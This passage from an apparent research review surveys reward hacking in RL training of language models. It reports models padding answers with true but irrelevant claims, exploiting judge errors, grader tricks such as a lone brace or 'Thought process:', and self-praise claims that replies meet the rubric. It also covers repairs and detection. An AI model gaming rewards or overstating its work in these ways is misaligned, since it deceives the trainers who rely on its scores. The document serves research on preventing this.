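
Adding a reward for detail can cause a different problem. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on questions that call for long answers. A fact-checking system split each answer into claims and searched the web for support. In the table, precision is the share of claims with support. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

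| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The second reward gave the best precision and more supported claims than rewarding precision alone, but GPT-4o judged its answers the worst. The model had padded them with true but barely relevant statements. When asked in an early experiment who Leon Wildes was, the model identified him as an immigration attorney, said that details about his work weren't readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. A model can therefore admit ignorance honestly and still earn most of its reward from padding.

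Chen, Kulikov and colleagues warn that rewarding precision can shorten answers, but the answers in their precision-only run contained more supported claims than before. Their formula may explain this, since it divides the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus one. An answer consisting of one supported claim therefore scores 0.5, while one consisting of 30 scores 0.97.

The relevance reward repaired most of the damage. A judge compared each answer with one from a reference model, and the trained model earned extra points if the judge rated its answer better. Giving more weight to detail brought some of the padding back.

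Chen, Asai and colleagues found a similar problem when they rewarded a model for the share of its claims that were supported. The model learned to give irrelevant facts or broad, trivially true statements, and its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 54.7 to 42.2.

*ClaimDiff-RL* reports that training with a judge that gave each caption one overall score reduced invented details but made captions shorter and increased omissions. When the judge had no reference caption, the model's score for describing the number of objects fell from 44.1 to 31.1. A reward that compared individual claims with a reference caption raised that score to 49.8, because leaving out an important fact also counted as an error.

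### Learning what the judge gets wrong

The earlier tests measured judges' mistakes on finished replies. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured what happened when a model trained against such a judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge, then had three stronger models regrade the replies using the same rubrics. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria the training judge had just begun to credit.

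On medical questions, all three stronger models rejected 39% of these new credits early in training and 65% by the end. On science questions, the share rose from 63% to 75%. GPT-4o mini had wrongly credited only about 10% of the criteria on the untrained model's medical replies. That figure covers all criteria, not just new credits, but a trainer who saw it would have had little warning. The trained model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain.

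Many of the judge's mistakes would also affect a reward for marked approximations. The judge often gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the reply met only some of those parts. "Shows which sentences rest on the notes and which don't" is such a criterion. In about 17% of the cases where the judge wrongly gave credit, the reply made the main claim but left out a required element, such as a reason or a qualifier. A missing "I think" would be the same kind of omission.

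A stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, reduced the problem. The share of new credits that the other models rejected stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend.

#### Which mistake comes first

To predict which mistake a model will exploit, a trainer needs to know both how often the model makes it and how often the judge accepts it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied judges that compare answers to mathematics problems with a reference answer. Some judges accept a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:" as correct. The small model they used almost never produced such tricks by itself, so they taught it to produce them occasionally and then trained it with GRPO.

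The model learned to exploit a trick in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first trick it exploited was the one with the highest product of the starting model's rate of producing it and the judge's rate of accepting it. That trick was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of the 12 runs. In each of four further runs, the researchers blocked one trick with a rule, and the model exploited another.

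For the aunt's letter, suppose the model adds a blanket disclaimer to 20% of its drafts and the judge mistakes it for sentence-level marking 10% of the time. The disclaimer then fools the judge in 2% of all drafts. If the model writes convincing but false tags in 1% of drafts and the judge accepts 90% of them, the tags fool it in 0.9%. Training should therefore reinforce the disclaimer first, even though the judge accepts the false tags at a much higher rate. The false tags could take over later. In several of the runs by Lyu and colleagues, a trick with a higher acceptance rate replaced the first one or spread after it.

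The model exploited the reward only on problems it usually failed at the start of training. When honest attempts rarely earn a reward, a successful trick scores far above the group's average. Requests that a model can only partly meet may carry the same risk.

#### Claims of honesty

A model can also earn credit by overstating the quality of its reply. In a run described in *OPD Before RL* (2026), the model increasingly claimed that its replies satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the requested derivation or explanation. The judge could still give these replies high scores. It often gave full marks to every reply to a prompt, so the scores could not be used to tell better replies from worse ones.

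The researchers regraded 3,082 suspicious replies with a judge they had told not to give credit for such claims alone, and the scores fell. Better instructions can therefore expose the trick in finished replies, but a model trained against those instructions might find another one. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists self-praise as a typical exploit, along with flattering the user and writing long replies.

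Under an honesty rubric, the equivalent would be a closing note that every invented sentence has been marked. No run described here has produced that exact claim, but in the confession experiment the model put "(12)" after an 11-word sentence, so it had already learned to write a label that only looked accurate.

### How far researchers have tested the repairs

Penalizing uncertainty markers on correct claims has the best support for short answers. RLCR does this by giving a correct answer a lower reward when the stated confidence is low, and its models learned to vary their confidence. None of these studies has tested the same penalty on phrases such as "I think" or on tags in a letter.

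Scoring each passage separately worked for captions. For text, *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) has the model attach a confidence to each claim. In the final stage of training, each correct claim earns 1, and every claim, right or wrong, incurs a small fixed penalty. If the penalty were 0.3, a claim with a 40% chance of being right would add 0.1 on average, while one with a 20% chance would lose 0.1. The penalty discourages padding with doubtful claims, but an obvious truth would still earn 0.7, so a trainer would probably also need to reward relevance. The final stage adjusts only the words of the claims, which protects the confidence estimates the model learned earlier.

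Giving the judge evidence helps it find errors. When *ClaimDiff-RL* removed the reference caption from its evaluation, the judge found 0.97 invented details per caption, down from 1.52 in the same captions. But the all-or-nothing reward penalized only claims that contradicted the documents, so it would still pass the invented line about chapel, which nothing in the woman's notes contradicts. To catch that line, the judge would need to reject unsupported lines unless the model had marked them as invented, a rule that remains untested.

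The effect of mixing in answerable questions depends on the starting model. Zhang and colleagues trained models on mixtures with 10% to 30% unanswerable questions and no separate reward for refusing. For the model without search examples, raising the answerable share from 70% to 90% reduced refusals on the test questions from 52.2% to 6.0% and increased correct answers from 30.5% to 48.3%. The fine-tuned model refused less than 2% of the time with either mixture, so it learned almost nothing about when to refuse from the mixture alone.

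The collapse theory suggests another way to choose the mixture of easy and hard questions. In the simulation with a penalty of 4.5, answering everything would break even if about 88% of the questions were easy, and the theory predicts no collapse above that share. However, Che and colleagues tested only the extreme case, in which they removed the reward signal from the hard questions.

Testing with a second judge can reveal when a model has learned to exploit the first. Doing this throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues developed a check that uses only the model being trained. They let the model see the rubric while it writes, then measure how likely it would be to write the same replies without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger judges' scores, so it could help a trainer decide when to stop.

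A second judge using the same rubric can miss what the rubric leaves out. Even after training with the stronger judge, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's replies, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model covered more of the required points but was less factually accurate than before. A rubric that rewards marking fabrication could have the same weakness if it doesn't require checking whether the unmarked sentences are true.
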